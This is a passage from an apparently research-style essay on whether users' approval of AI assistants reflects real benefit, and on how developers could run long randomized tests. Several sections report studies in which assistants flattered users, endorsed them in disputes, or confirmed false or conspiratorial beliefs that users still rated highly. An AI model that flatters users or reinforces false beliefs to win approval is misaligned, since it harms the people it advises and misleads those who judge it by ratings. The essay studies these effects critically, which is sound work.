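A cheaper design keeps the versions apart only until the user has made her decision. Both groups then move to the newest version, while the developer keeps a record of who was in which group. This measures the effect of the advice given around the decision, but not any help or harm from the assistant afterwards. The design also partly answers the objection that developers replace models too quickly for slow results to be useful. The results would come too late for the release being tested, but if people are better off when the assistant asks more questions, the developer can build that behavior into later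 models.

After six months, a survey firm emails and phones everyone in both arms. The interviewers don't know who had which version, and they offer everyone the same payment and make the same number of attempts to reach them. They can't rely on a survey inside the app, which would miss people who had stopped using the assistant, perhaps because of its advice.

The interviewers ask whether she took the job, whether she is still in it, and whether she would make the same choice again. They also ask how satisfied she is with her work situation as a whole, and this should be the main measure, because people who refused the offer can answer it too. It may seem more natural to compare satisfaction among people who took the job, but the versions may affect who takes it. In this invented example, each arm has 1,000 people:

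| | Current version | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Took the job | 500 | 300 |
| Satisfied, among those who took it | 400 (80%) | 270 (90%) |
| Satisfied, among those who refused it | 350 (70%) | 420 (60%) |
| Satisfied, among everyone assigned | 750 (75%) | 690 (69%) |

The candidate version looks better among people who took the new job because its questions put off everyone except those who were surest. Some of the people it put off would have been happy in the job. Only the last row shows that the candidate version left people worse off overall.

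The final analysis is therefore an intention-to-treat comparison, which includes everyone assigned to a version, even people who ignored the advice, asked a competitor's assistant or gave up on AI. Allcott and colleagues reported this kind of comparison and also estimated the effect on people who stayed off the platform. The intention-to-treat comparison is more useful for a release decision because a developer can't make its users follow advice. The analysts still have to deal with people who don't answer the survey. They should also publish their main measure and method before they see any results, as Allcott and colleagues did, so that nobody can choose the most favorable outcome.

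Developers already do much of this work:

| Step | What companies already do | What the developer would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Find eligible users | Classify messages by topic and by signs of distress | Run the classifier before the assistant replies |
| Assign users and keep them in their arms | Give each user the same version for a week or two | Keep both versions for months, or at least keep the record of who had which |
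| Obtain consent | Meta invited users to its 2020 studies through their feeds | A similar invitation inside an assistant |
| Contact both arms | Allcott and colleagues surveyed people whose accounts were deactivated | Contact details that work after someone leaves, and an outside survey firm |
| Record the outcome | Log clicks, visits and ratings | Survey answers on work and satisfaction |
| Compare the arms | Calculate averages and confidence intervals | A rule for people who don't answer |

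Most of the new work is reaching people after they have left and asking them good questions. A developer could hire survey researchers, who have long done both.

The payments to participants need not be large by a developer's standards. Allcott and colleagues paid $5 for the first survey and $20 for each later one. At those rates, one survey before assignment and one six months later would cost $25 per person, or $500,000 for 20,000 people. Interviewers and the computing needed to run an old version would add to that. The total would also rise if one version of an assistant made so little difference to people's working lives that the study needed many more participants.

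## Whether approval and return track benefit to users

No published experiment has measured outcomes among an assistant's general users. The nearest evidence on whether people are better off with the versions they prefer comes from smaller studies that measured both how much people liked or used a chatbot and how those same people fared by some other standard.

Approval and return might be unrelated to benefit, in which case a developer that uses them to choose between versions mostly wastes its tests. It would be much more serious if people tended to prefer the version that serves them worse.

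### More use without clear gains

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined three ways of talking (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice) with three kinds of topic (personal, non-personal or anything the participant liked). Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning compulsive use that causes trouble elsewhere in life.

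People with the engaging voice used ChatGPT for 6.16 minutes a day, compared with 5.56 for the neutral voice and 4.35 for text. A developer that scored versions by time spent would release the engaging voice, which had 42% more use than text. In the main analysis, people given that voice were also slightly less lonely than text users, less dependent on the chatbot and less prone to problematic use. Defenders of engagement as a measure could fairly cite this as a case where the version people used most also helped them a little.

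However, the analysis holds daily use constant, and the voice itself changed daily use. It estimates what the engaging voice does to people who talk for as long as text users do. A developer that releases the voice also gives people the extra minutes, so the comparison it needs is the plain one between everyone assigned to each arm. In a linear regression, that difference equals the adjusted difference plus the coefficient for one more minute a day multiplied by the extra minutes, here 1.81. The last column applies this to the published coefficients, read as points on each scale:

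| Outcome | Engaging voice minus text, at equal use | Each extra daily minute | Implied difference, use not held equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (1 to 4) | −0.03 | +0.03 | +0.02 |
| Time with people (0 to 5) | +0.03 | −0.05 | −0.06 |
| Emotional dependence (1 to 5) | −0.11 | +0.10 | +0.07 |
| Problematic use (1 to 5) | −0.04 | +0.04 | +0.03 |

All four signs reverse in the last column. That column comes from rounded figures and has no margins of error, so it isn't evidence that the voice harmed anyone. But the reversal means the small advantages at equal use can't count as evidence that releasing the more-used version would help people. The differences are tiny in either column.

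At equal levels of chatbot use, people assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than people who chose their own topics, but less dependent on the chatbot. A developer measuring later outcomes would still have to decide whether loneliness or dependence matters more.

Across all arms of the experiment, people who spent more time with ChatGPT also finished the month lonelier, saw less of other people, and were more dependent on the chatbot. This is only a correlation, because the researchers allowed for how lonely and sociable people were at the start but did not assign anyone to heavy use. Someone whose relationship ends in the second week may become lonelier and talk to the chatbot more, without either causing the other. The researchers first measured dependence and problematic use after a week of chatting, so the analysis misses any changes in them during that week.

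The study also had no group without a chatbot. On average, participants became slightly less lonely and slightly less sociable, but Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain this. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), written jointly with the Media Lab, adds that all participants were in the United States and that effects on well-being might take longer to appear. It also reports that emotional use of ChatGPT is concentrated in a small group, whose outcomes may not be noticeable in a platform's averages.

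A smaller trial measured people's diets as well as their feelings. *When LLMs Can't Help* (Li, Balloccu and colleagues, 2025) compared three versions of a chatbot that reads users' food diaries and reports their progress toward their goals. One group got the basic version, which fills in fixed templates. Another got the same messages reworded by a language model. The third got the reworded messages, and a fine-tuned model also counseled them on problems such as eating under stress. Of the 87 people who started, 81 completed the seven weeks, with 26 to 28 in each group.

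The table gives averages for the first and last weeks. A smaller distance from a goal is better, and the mood scores come from a standard questionnaire.

| | Basic | Reworded | Reworded with counseling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days of use per week | 5.31 → 4.38 | 5.30 → 4.74 | 4.93 → 5.14 |
| Distance from calorie goal | 22.0% → 21.3% | 25.4% → 24.3% | 26.7% → 23.4% |
| Distance from sugar goal | 52.9% → 50.3% | 49.0% → 49.3% | 50.0% → 53.1% |
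| Positive mood | 15.5 → 15.4 | 14.8 → 16.8 | 14.3 → 14.3 |
| Negative mood | 8.6 → 8.4 | 10.7 → 9.8 | 8.3 → 8.8 |

The counseling version was the only one that people used on more days at the end than at the start, and its advantage over the basic version was statistically significant (p = 0.02). It did not clearly improve users' diet or mood. The only significant dietary difference was in carbohydrates, where the counseling group improved relative to the group with reworded messages. The researchers made 18 dietary comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one significant result in that many.

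The same caution applies to the extra days of use, which were the only clear result among nine comparisons of engagement. The chatbot also offered counseling every Friday, so on some of those days people may have used it only because it prompted them. A trial this small could easily miss a modest benefit, and calorie intake did move in the right direction by more than in the other groups.

Approval was no better a guide to whether users benefited. Before the trial, 20 crowd workers preferred the reworded messages to the template messages about 65% of the time. Participants who received the reworded messages for seven weeks did not clearly use the chatbot more than the basic group, and their diets were no better.

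### Liking, wanting and being helped

In both experiments, the versions differed in several ways at once. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied a single trait, which they call relationship-seeking. A relationship-seeking model jokes, claims to have feelings and experiences, and shows a personal interest in the user.

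A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers called activations. Kirk and colleagues found a direction in the activations of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B that corresponds to relationship-seeking. They added that direction, multiplied by a number λ, to the activations while the model wrote its replies. They used five values of λ, from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (very warm). At zero the model behaves as usual.

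The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults, chosen to match the census, to one of the five versions. Participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% finished. The researchers also randomized whether people discussed emotional or political topics and whether the model could draw on earlier conversations. After each session, people rated the model from 0 to 100.

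Averaged over the month, people rated the warm versions 7.4 points more engaging and 5.4 points more likeable than the cold ones, but not more helpful (a difference of 0.2 points, with a 95% interval from −1.9 to 2.3). Warmth also made no detectable difference to their well-being after four weeks. The estimated effect on emotional health, which combined depression, anxiety and general well-being, was zero, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations. The estimated effect on social health, which combined loneliness and social connection, was 0.04 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.10.

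This is the clearest case of approval and benefit being unrelated. The intervals rule out all but very small average losses over the month, so it is not a case of harm. People also felt slightly better right after talking to a warm version, and a defender of such versions could argue that a pleasant ten minutes needs no further justification. But a developer that chose a version for how engaging people found it, expecting it to improve their lives, would have been wrong.

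A shorter test would have found a larger advantage for the warm versions. They were 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only four points more engaging by the twentieth. The warm versions became less engaging by 0.17 points per session, while the cold ones became more engaging by 0.19. On these figures, a test covering the first five weekdays would have found an advantage of about ten points. If both trends had stayed linear, the advantage would have disappeared a little over two weeks after the twentieth session.

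A longer test therefore helps a developer who is measuring approval, but it may not help one who is measuring return. Each week, Kirk and colleagues asked how sad people felt when conversations ended. Sadness was six points higher with the warm versions and grew faster over the month. People given a warm version were also more inclined to seek companionship from AI in future, by 5.8 points. They seem to have kept wanting to talk to the AI even though they enjoyed it less than before, and a count of return visits would reflect that desire.

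That last step is an inference, because participants were asked to talk to the model every weekday, so the trial did not measure voluntary return. The one test of behavior came at the end, when participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the model. Overall, 44% did, but the rate did not differ reliably between the warm and cold versions as groups.

Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked when the model was steered towards warmth at a strength (λ) of about 0.5, while the warmest version put people off. The researchers estimate that the median model released in 2025 behaved like their steered model at a λ of 0.28. A developer that kept choosing the more engaging version would therefore move towards the level of warmth at which people become most attached, but not beyond it.

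The comparison between emotional and political conversations comes closer to showing a conflict between what people like and what benefits them. People found emotional conversations more likeable and engaging at first, and they relied on the model more when they had them. After a month, the emotional health of people who had these conversations was 0.06 standard deviations worse than that of people who had discussed politics. It was no worse than that of people in a separate study who had talked to the model only once, so Kirk and colleagues suggest that people who had emotional conversations missed out on a benefit rather than being harmed directly. This explanation is uncertain because the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two studies.

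Well-being scales cover a person's whole life, and ten minutes of chat a day might be too little to change the scores. A developer might prefer to measure whether people act on an assistant's advice, which at least shows that they took it seriously. Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, studied this in 2025. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalized models, summarizes their finding that people reported following the assistant's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations.

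The experiment by Luettgau and colleagues was also randomized. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) reports that they, like Kirk and colleagues, found no discernible long-term benefit to well-being. So acting on advice is another proxy for benefit. It shows that the assistant influenced someone or recommended what they already meant to do. For example, a person told to see a dentist may have been putting off the appointment for months. Bad advice also produces a high score if people follow it. But good career advice may improve a person's work without affecting a general measure of well-being a few weeks later, so finding no benefit on that measure doesn't prove the advice was useless.

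### High ratings for advice that may do harm

Most of the evidence that users can approve of replies that are bad for them comes from advice about dealing with other people. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 American participants. In two of them, participants imagined being the person Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute, then read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of that person's actions. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a model over eight turns. The model was either about as sycophantic as commercial assistants or instructed not to be sycophantic.

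Each person met only one kind of reply, as in an A/B test. The table gives the difference between the sycophantic and non-sycophantic arms, on scales from 1 to 7:

| Experiment | People | Felt in the right | Willing to repair | Quality of the reply | Would return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Imagined dispute, "human" or "AI" author | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
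| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

In all three experiments, people rated the sycophantic reply higher and were more inclined to come back, but they became less willing to apologize or change their behavior. A team that used either ratings or intended return to decide which version to launch would choose the sycophantic one each time. The effects were smallest in the live chat, which was the most realistic experiment and is probably the best guide to an ordinary conversation.

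Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had already reported the first and last experiments in a preprint of the same title. The experiment they added before publication in *Science* is a partial replication. The researchers told half the participants that a person had written the reply. Those participants rated its quality 0.64 points higher than participants who believed it came from an AI, but the reply changed both groups' views of the dispute to the same extent.

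How strongly these results bear on benefit depends on whether the participants should have reconciled. In the imagined disputes, a crowd had at least judged them to be at fault, but in the live chats nobody heard the other side, and some participants may have been right not to give in. More willingness to apologize would be a bad outcome for a person whose partner mistreats her.

The study also had no neutral arm, because participants tended to take neutral replies as approval. The non-sycophantic model used for comparison disapproved of what people had done, so part of the difference may come from criticism making people more conciliatory, and not from flattery making them less so. The main measures were also intentions stated straight after one conversation. The closest measure of behavior was a message that participants wrote to the other person, in which 75% of those who had read a non-sycophantic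 reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a sycophantic one. Nobody checked whether the real conflicts were later resolved.

Sharma and colleagues studied real conversations with Anthropic's Claude for what they call disempowerment potential, meaning that a conversation could lead a user to believe something false, let the assistant make a moral judgment for her, or let it take over an action that ought to express her own values. For example, the assistant might confirm a user's belief that she is the victim of a conspiracy, or write every message she sends to a man she is dating. A language model classified the conversations so that no person had to read them.

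Severe cases were rare. The most common type, severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand of the 1.5 million conversations sampled. The researchers also examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three types, conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs-up than the average rated conversation. The pattern was the same within each subject area, so it isn't just that users rate conversations about relationships more generously than those about debugging code.

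These conversations were not assigned at random, so people who ask an assistant to manage their love life may simply be more generous raters. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply. Few users leave ratings, and those who do are unusual. A conversation with the potential for harm may also cause none. For example, a shy man may be glad of a ready-made message and lose nothing by sending it. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings could reflect a lasting human wish to defer to someone else.

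The Claude study is suggestive on its own, and the experiments by Cheng and colleagues make it more convincing. Those experiments assigned replies at random and found the same direction of approval, though in an artificial setting with paid participants. ChatGPT users also preferred the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025. There is fairly good evidence that people seeking personal advice approve of some replies that serve them badly, but how much harm results is still largely unknown.

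### Cases where ratings and results agree

The Claude study also has evidence that approval tracks benefit. Some users reported, within the same conversation, that they had acted on Claude's words and regretted it. In about 50 cases, users had sent messages written or coached by Claude to partners, relatives or people they were dating, and many immediately said the words did not feel like their own. Conversations in which an action or a value judgment had gone wrong in this way got far fewer thumbs-up than average.

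The low ratings for these conversations are partly circular, because the classifier often identified the conversations by the user's expressions of regret, and someone who has just told the assistant that it made her do something stupid is unlikely to rate it well. Even so, the ratings show that people withdraw their approval once they see a bad result and blame the assistant for it. People who had come to believe something false with the assistant's help, and had not noticed, gave above-average ratings.

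Participants in Kirk and colleagues' study also distinguished between a pleasant model and a useful one when asked specific questions. They found the warm versions more engaging but no more helpful. They rated emotional conversations 4.3 points less helpful than political ones, which is consistent with the small difference in their emotional health, although they found emotional conversations slightly more likeable over the month. A thumbs-up button doesn't separate these judgments. Asking users whether an answer helped might be a better measure than asking whether they liked it, and developers could easily try it.

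Asking users about the quality of advice instead of its pleasantness would not always work. Cheng and colleagues did this, and participants still preferred the reply that endorsed them. *Tailored to you*, the personalization study, cites a more encouraging experiment by Landes and colleagues, in which people seldom adopted moral advice that came with bad justifications. People can apparently reject advice when its reasoning is obviously poor. A flattering account of a quarrel is harder to spot because the other person isn't there to contradict it.

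Approval and return track benefit most clearly when users can check the work, as in Cursor's test of semantic search and Wang and colleagues' test of search on a social platform. In both tests, users showed fewer signs of dissatisfaction with the better version, but neither test measured outcomes months later.

The evidence is less clear for learning. More use was associated with more learning in *StudentBench*, but in the trial across 19 universities, the teacher-designed tools improved learning without improving activity or ratings.

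Developers can also use people's preferences through a preference model instead of relying directly on thumbs ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested one trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts likely to draw a disempowering answer, had Claude produce up to 32 replies to each, and kept the reply that the preference model scored highest. The share of kept replies that were disempowering stayed about the same however many Claude produced. Users approved of disempowering conversations more than average, so the raw ratings would suggest an increase. However, the model that graded the replies for disempowerment was inconsistent enough to hide a modest effect.

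### How soon and how clearly a user can tell

These results fit the view that approval is a sign of benefit only when users can tell whether they were helped. The table orders common uses roughly by how soon users can tell. The timings are estimates, and the last column gives the evidence.

| Use | When the result shows | Can she trace it to the assistant? | Do approval or use agree with the result? |
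|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing code that crashes | Minutes | Yes | Yes, at Cursor |
| Finding a document | Minutes | Usually | Yes, in the test by Wang and colleagues |
| Sending a difficult message | Hours or days | Yes, if it goes badly | Yes, once users say they regret it, in the data of Sharma and colleagues |
| Learning a subject | Weeks | Partly, because she also has teachers | Mixed |
| Changing a diet | Weeks or months | Poorly | No clear gain from more use, in a small trial |
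| Deciding whether to apologize | Months, if ever | Poorly | No, for the intentions measured by Cheng and colleagues |
| Talking for company | Months, if ever | Poorly | No, according to Kirk and colleagues |
| Choosing a job | A year or more | Poorly | Nobody has published a test |
| Checking a suspicion that is false | Perhaps never | No | No: ratings were above average |

Whether approval tracks benefit doesn't depend only on the subject of the conversation. For example, a user may ask for help after a quarrel with her sister. If the assistant writes something cruel and she sends it, her sister may reply within the hour, and the user will know the assistant was to blame. If the assistant persuades her that she has nothing to apologize for, she sends nothing, gets no reply, and may attribute the silence to her sister's stubbornness. Approval is therefore a better indicator of harm from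 bad actions than of harm from failing to take good ones.

Coding has a similar division between crashes that appear at once and security flaws that stay hidden. A developer that sorted conversations only by topic would put conversations with either problem in the most reliable group.

Waiting longer before asking for a rating would help with some of these uses. A student can judge a tutor better after her exam than before it, and someone who changed her diet can weigh herself. Waiting would help less with a choice of job, and it may not help at all with a false belief. Sharma and colleagues found that most users who had acted on a delusion that Claude had encouraged still believed it, even when they had lost money or ended relationships over it. These users might well give the same thumbs-up a year later. A developer would learn of the damage only by measuring something other than the users'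 opinion of the assistant, such as their debts or whether they still speak to their families.

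## Whether later effects would be large enough to detect

Even if a developer found out about users' debts and friendships a year after a test, the difference between two versions might be too small to distinguish from chance. Large platforms can detect tiny differences in what people do inside the product. With about 70 million users in each arm, Wang and colleagues could detect a change in retention of less than 0.04%. But they had logs for every user, whereas few users would answer a survey a year later. Most of those who did would never have asked the assistant about anything that could change their lives.

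### The smallest effect a test can find

The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true difference that a test would reliably find. "Reliably" usually means that 80% of tests would detect a difference of that size at the 5% significance level. *Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation* (2024) suggests calculating it in advance, especially for teams that can't choose their sample size, to see whether the test could detect only an unrealistically large effect.

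For two arms of equal size, *All about sample-size calculations for A/B testing* (2023) gives the standard formula, which with the usual thresholds is:

n = 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ δ²

Here n is the number of people analyzed in each arm, σ is the standard deviation of the outcome, and δ is the true difference. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of success. If analysts measure δ in standard deviations, σ is 1 and the formula becomes:

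n per arm ≈ 15.7 ÷ δ²

Halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed to detect it. The table is based on an assumed survey response rate of 2%. Its first two effects, both on people's emotional state, come from *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025).

| Effect (δ) | Example | Respondents per arm | Invitations per arm |
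|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | An average psychological intervention | 215 | 11,000 |
| 0.06 | Six weeks off Facebook instead of one | 4,400 | 218,000 |
| 0.01 | A new version, invented | 157,000 | 7.8 million |
| 0.0005 | The same version, if it affects one user in twenty | 63 million | 3.1 billion |

In the last row, the version changes the outcome by 0.01 standard deviations for one user in twenty and has no effect on the rest. If the developer analyzes everyone, the average effect is 20 times smaller, so the test needs 400 times as many people. The developer would have to invite 3.1 billion people per arm, but only about 1.2 billion used ChatGPT each week in October 2026, according to Search Engine Journal's *History Of ChatGPT*.

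Nobody knows which row is realistic for two versions of an assistant. *Close Enough?* (2022), which covers 1,673 randomized tests of Facebook advertisements, gives some idea of how small the effects of a digital product can be. The median effect was 0.0279 standard deviations for the outcomes furthest from a purchase, 0.0127 for those in between and 0.0036 for those closest to a purchase. If assistants follow the same pattern, a version will change what people do in the app much more than it changes their lives. Advice about a job probably matters more to people than an advertisement does, but they also get advice from their families and have reasons of their own.

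The outcome may also be very noisy. *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015) analyzed 25 field experiments, most of which reached millions of customers. The median confidence interval for the return on the advertising was still more than 100 percentage points wide, because spending varies so much between customers. Its standard deviation was commonly ten times the average. At that ratio, detecting a 1% change in the average takes 15.7 million people per arm. A developer would probably do better to ask users about satisfaction on a fixed scale than about money.

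The developer of an assistant with many users can still detect some effects that matter. Suppose each arm has 12 million people, or 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users. If 5% of them are deciding on a job offer and 2% of those answer the survey, the developer has 12,000 answers per arm and can detect an effect of about 0.036 standard deviations or more. That threshold is slightly smaller than the effect of 0.041 that Allcott and colleagues found for leaving Instagram. If about 75% of people are satisfied with their work, 0.036 standard deviations is about 1.6 percentage points. If the developer also asks everyone the same question before the test, and the earlier and later answers correlate at 0.7, adjusting for the earlier answers cuts the required sample by about half.

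This test could miss an important effect. If 5% of all 1.2 billion users face such a decision, an effect of one percentage point would change the outcome for 600,000 people. A result of exactly zero would still have a 95% interval that rules out a loss of more than about 1.1 points.

### Surveys inside the app

The cheapest way to get more answers is to show a question inside the assistant, but this reaches only people who still use it. In an invented example, each version has 1,000 users and benefits half of them. With either version, 80% of the people who benefited keep using the assistant. Among those who didn't benefit, 60% keep using version A and 40% keep using version B.

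| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Users who benefited | 500 | 500 |
| Of these, still using the assistant | 400 | 400 |
| Users who did not benefit | 500 | 500 |
| Of these, still using the assistant | 300 | 200 |
| Benefited, among those the survey reaches | 400 of 700 (57%) | 400 of 600 (67%) |

Version B looks ten points better only because it drove away more of the people it failed. This false gap is statistically significant even with these small numbers, and a bigger survey would only make it look more certain.

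An email survey can go wrong in the way Yildiz and colleagues simulated if the version affects who answers. Suppose 2% of each arm would answer whichever version they had, and another 0.2% of version B's users answer because they are annoyed. If those extra people are 0.4 standard deviations less satisfied than the rest, version B's average falls by 0.036 standard deviations, which is as large as the smallest effect the test could detect. A difference of 0.2 percentage points in the response rate is enough to produce a false result because so few people answer.

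Asking users to consent before assignment largely avoids this problem, because most people who refuse do so before they have a version. In the Facebook deactivation experiment, 90% of the people in the main analysis answered the final survey, and the group that stayed off Facebook longer was about two percentage points more likely to answer it. Even if those extra people had differed from the others by one standard deviation, they would have moved the group's average by only about 0.02 standard deviations.

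### Obstacles particular to assistants

Developers often replace the models behind their assistants. According to Search Engine Journal, ChatGPT got GPT-5.1 on November 12, 2025, GPT-5.2 on December 11, GPT-5.4 on March 5, 2026, GPT-5.5 on April 23, GPT-5.6 on July 9, and GPT-6 (in ordinary chats) on October 7. That is a new model about every nine weeks, and a developer can also change the system prompt between releases.

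If both arms move to a new model after nine weeks, any effect that depends on continued use may fade, though the effects of one-time decisions would fade less. Suppose a version improves people's mood by 0.04 standard deviations and the gain halves every month after they stop using that version. The developer would need 9,800 people per arm to detect the initial gain, but 2.5 million per arm to detect what remains four months after the switch.

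A developer could also test a behavior instead of a model. It could instruct the assistant in one arm to ask questions before giving advice, and keep that instruction in the system prompt each time both arms move to a new model. The instruction may work differently in each model, so the result would be an average across models. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes a related difficulty at other platforms. Teams there keep updating one arm of a long experiment, so the experiment measures a series of changes. The paper, which reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, names chatbots as a product with a similar problem.

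A long test also has to share users with many other tests. According to Sigerson and colleagues, platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to over 100,000 experiments a year. If a second team assigns the same users independently, its test adds noise but affects both arms about equally. But the effects differ between arms if a new feature works only with the newest model, because only one arm gets it. Tests that can't overlap need separate users, and the users in an arm reserved for six months could otherwise have been in 26 consecutive one-week tests.

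Many people use more than one assistant, so a participant who dislikes an answer from her assigned version can ask a competitor's assistant. Allcott and colleagues found this kind of substitution when they tracked participants' phone use. People who left Facebook spent 37 fewer minutes a day on it but only nine fewer minutes on all apps combined, and people who left Instagram spent all the freed time on other apps. If 30% of participants in both arms get the advice they act on elsewhere, the measured effect shrinks by 30% and the test needs about twice as many people. The smaller effect is still the right one to use for a release decision, as in any intention-to-treat comparison.

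### The cost of keeping an old model

A holdout requires keeping the old model running. Sigerson and colleagues list the drawbacks as extra engineering, maintenance and the loss to users who don't get the improvement. In *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* (August 2026), John Tribbia of Google writes that business platforms often can't keep a control group because of maintenance costs and the inconsistency of having users on different versions.

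Companies may be able to keep an old version of a consumer assistant running long enough for a long experiment. OpenAI kept GPT-4o available to paying subscribers for about six months after GPT-5 came out, so it can serve an old model beside a new one when enough people want it. At least seven platforms have run experiments on single features for three months or more, according to Sigerson and colleagues. The old model would need to serve only the people who had agreed to take part, which is 240,000 people if 2% consent in the example with 12 million users per arm.

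Tribbia's alternative needs no control group. A model is better at some tasks than others, so two people with the same version can get answers of different quality, and the method compares such people. The analyst first records how each user divides their time between tasks, such as coding and creative writing, over the seven weeks before a new version arrives. Human raters score the new version on each task. The analyst then averages those scores for each user, weighted by the time the user had spent on each task, and tests whether users with higher averages were active on more days. Fixing the weights in advance matters because people may shift towards the tasks that the new version does well.

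Tribbia's paper tests the method only on synthetic data, with 100,000 simulated users, three versions and an effect built into the simulation. The method recovered 81–88% of the effect on active days, and correcting for measurement error raised this to 102%. For the risk that a user leaves, the uncorrected estimate was already 136% of the true effect, and the correction raised it to 158%.

The simulation can't show whether the method's main assumption holds for real people. Programmers and novelists may change how much they use an assistant for reasons unrelated to its quality, as the paper acknowledges. This would be a bigger problem for later outcomes than for the engagement measures in the paper. Programmers' salaries and job prospects differ from novelists' regardless of which assistant they use, and a downturn in one industry could easily be mistaken for the effect of a model.

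### Predicting a later outcome from early measures

A developer that can't wait a year for the later outcome could predict it from what it measures after a month. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) shows how to combine several early measures, called surrogates, into one prediction. The developer uses data on other people, whose early measures and later outcome it already has, to build a formula that predicts the later outcome from the early measures. It then applies the formula to everyone in the experiment, whose early measures it has but whose later outcome it doesn't yet know, and compares the average predictions in the two arms.

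The surrogate index for a person is the average later outcome (Y) among people with the same early measures (s) and the same background (x):

index(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

If the formula is linear, the predicted effect of a version is a weighted sum:

predicted effect = γ₁τ₁ + γ₂τ₂ + …

Each τ is the version's effect on one early measure, and each γ is how much one unit of that measure adds to the predicted outcome. Suppose an extra point of job satisfaction after one month predicts 0.4 points more satisfaction after a year, and having written job terms predicts another 0.6. A version that raises early satisfaction by 0.10 points and the share of people with written terms by five percentage points then has a predicted effect on satisfaction after a year of 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.07 points.

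The prediction is right on average if three conditions hold:

- The arms are comparable at the start, which random assignment takes care of.
- The early measures capture everything the version does to the later outcome. Two people with the same early measures and background must have the same prospects, whichever version they used. Athey and colleagues call this surrogacy.
- The early measures predict the outcome equally well for people in the experiment and for the people used to build the formula. This is comparability.

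Athey and colleagues tried the method on a job-training program in Riverside, California, where earlier researchers had randomly assigned 5,445 welfare recipients and followed their employment for nine years. The program raised the employment rate by 6.4 percentage points on average over that time. Athey and colleagues set the later Riverside data aside, built the index from people in three other places, and checked how soon they could have predicted the result:

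| Quarters of early data | Average effect so far | Effect predicted by the index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 2 | 8.7 | 3.3 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

After six quarters, the index was close to the nine-year result, while projecting the early gain forward would have given nearly twice that result. Two quarters were not enough, and *Orthogonal Learner for Estimating Heterogeneous Long-Term Treatment Effects* (2026) notes that the data violate surrogacy with two quarters but don't strongly reject it with six or more. The task was easier than predicting satisfaction from a month of chats, because the nine-year average includes the early quarters.

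Business data give some further support. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) found that, after the first month, estimates from a surrogate index were indistinguishable from estimates based on actual customer revenue over 18 months.

### How a new version can break the prediction

Athey and colleagues give an example from advertising. Among people who see informative ads, those who click are more likely to buy. A clickbait ad gets more clicks without making anyone want the product, so a formula that predicts sales from clicks, based on data from the informative ads, would wrongly predict more sales.

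A new version of an assistant could do the same with reassurance. If it tells all users that they chose well, their early satisfaction might rise by 0.30 points with no change in their jobs. The formula above would then predict a gain of 0.12 points after a year, more than for the version that helped. Meta's return predictor, which got the direction wrong for 22 candidates in a row, shows that a formula can fail this way when the candidates differ from those used to fit it. Early measures that don't depend on the user's opinion, such as whether she has the terms in writing, would make the index harder to inflate with reassurance.

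The formula can also be wrong from the start. A cheerful person will probably be more satisfied both after a month and after a year, so the two correlate even if raising one doesn't raise the other. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that a hidden common cause like this makes an index overestimate later effects. A change can even raise early engagement and lower later retention, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a modified index for cases with hidden common causes. The ordinary index also tends to give narrow confidence intervals, and Sigerson and colleagues point out that these don't account for the risk that its assumptions are false.

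A released model keeps affecting people after the early measurements end. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) estimates the effects of lasting treatments by linking predictions from one period to the next. This helps if the treatment stays the same, but an assistant may be running a different model two months later.

Platform experts worry less about this than the theory might suggest. Most participants in the workshop said early and late effects seldom have opposite signs. In 95% of 200 Netflix tests, the decision after two weeks would have been the same as the decision after two months. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023), also based on 200 Netflix tests, concludes that running more and faster tests is worth the loss of reliability.

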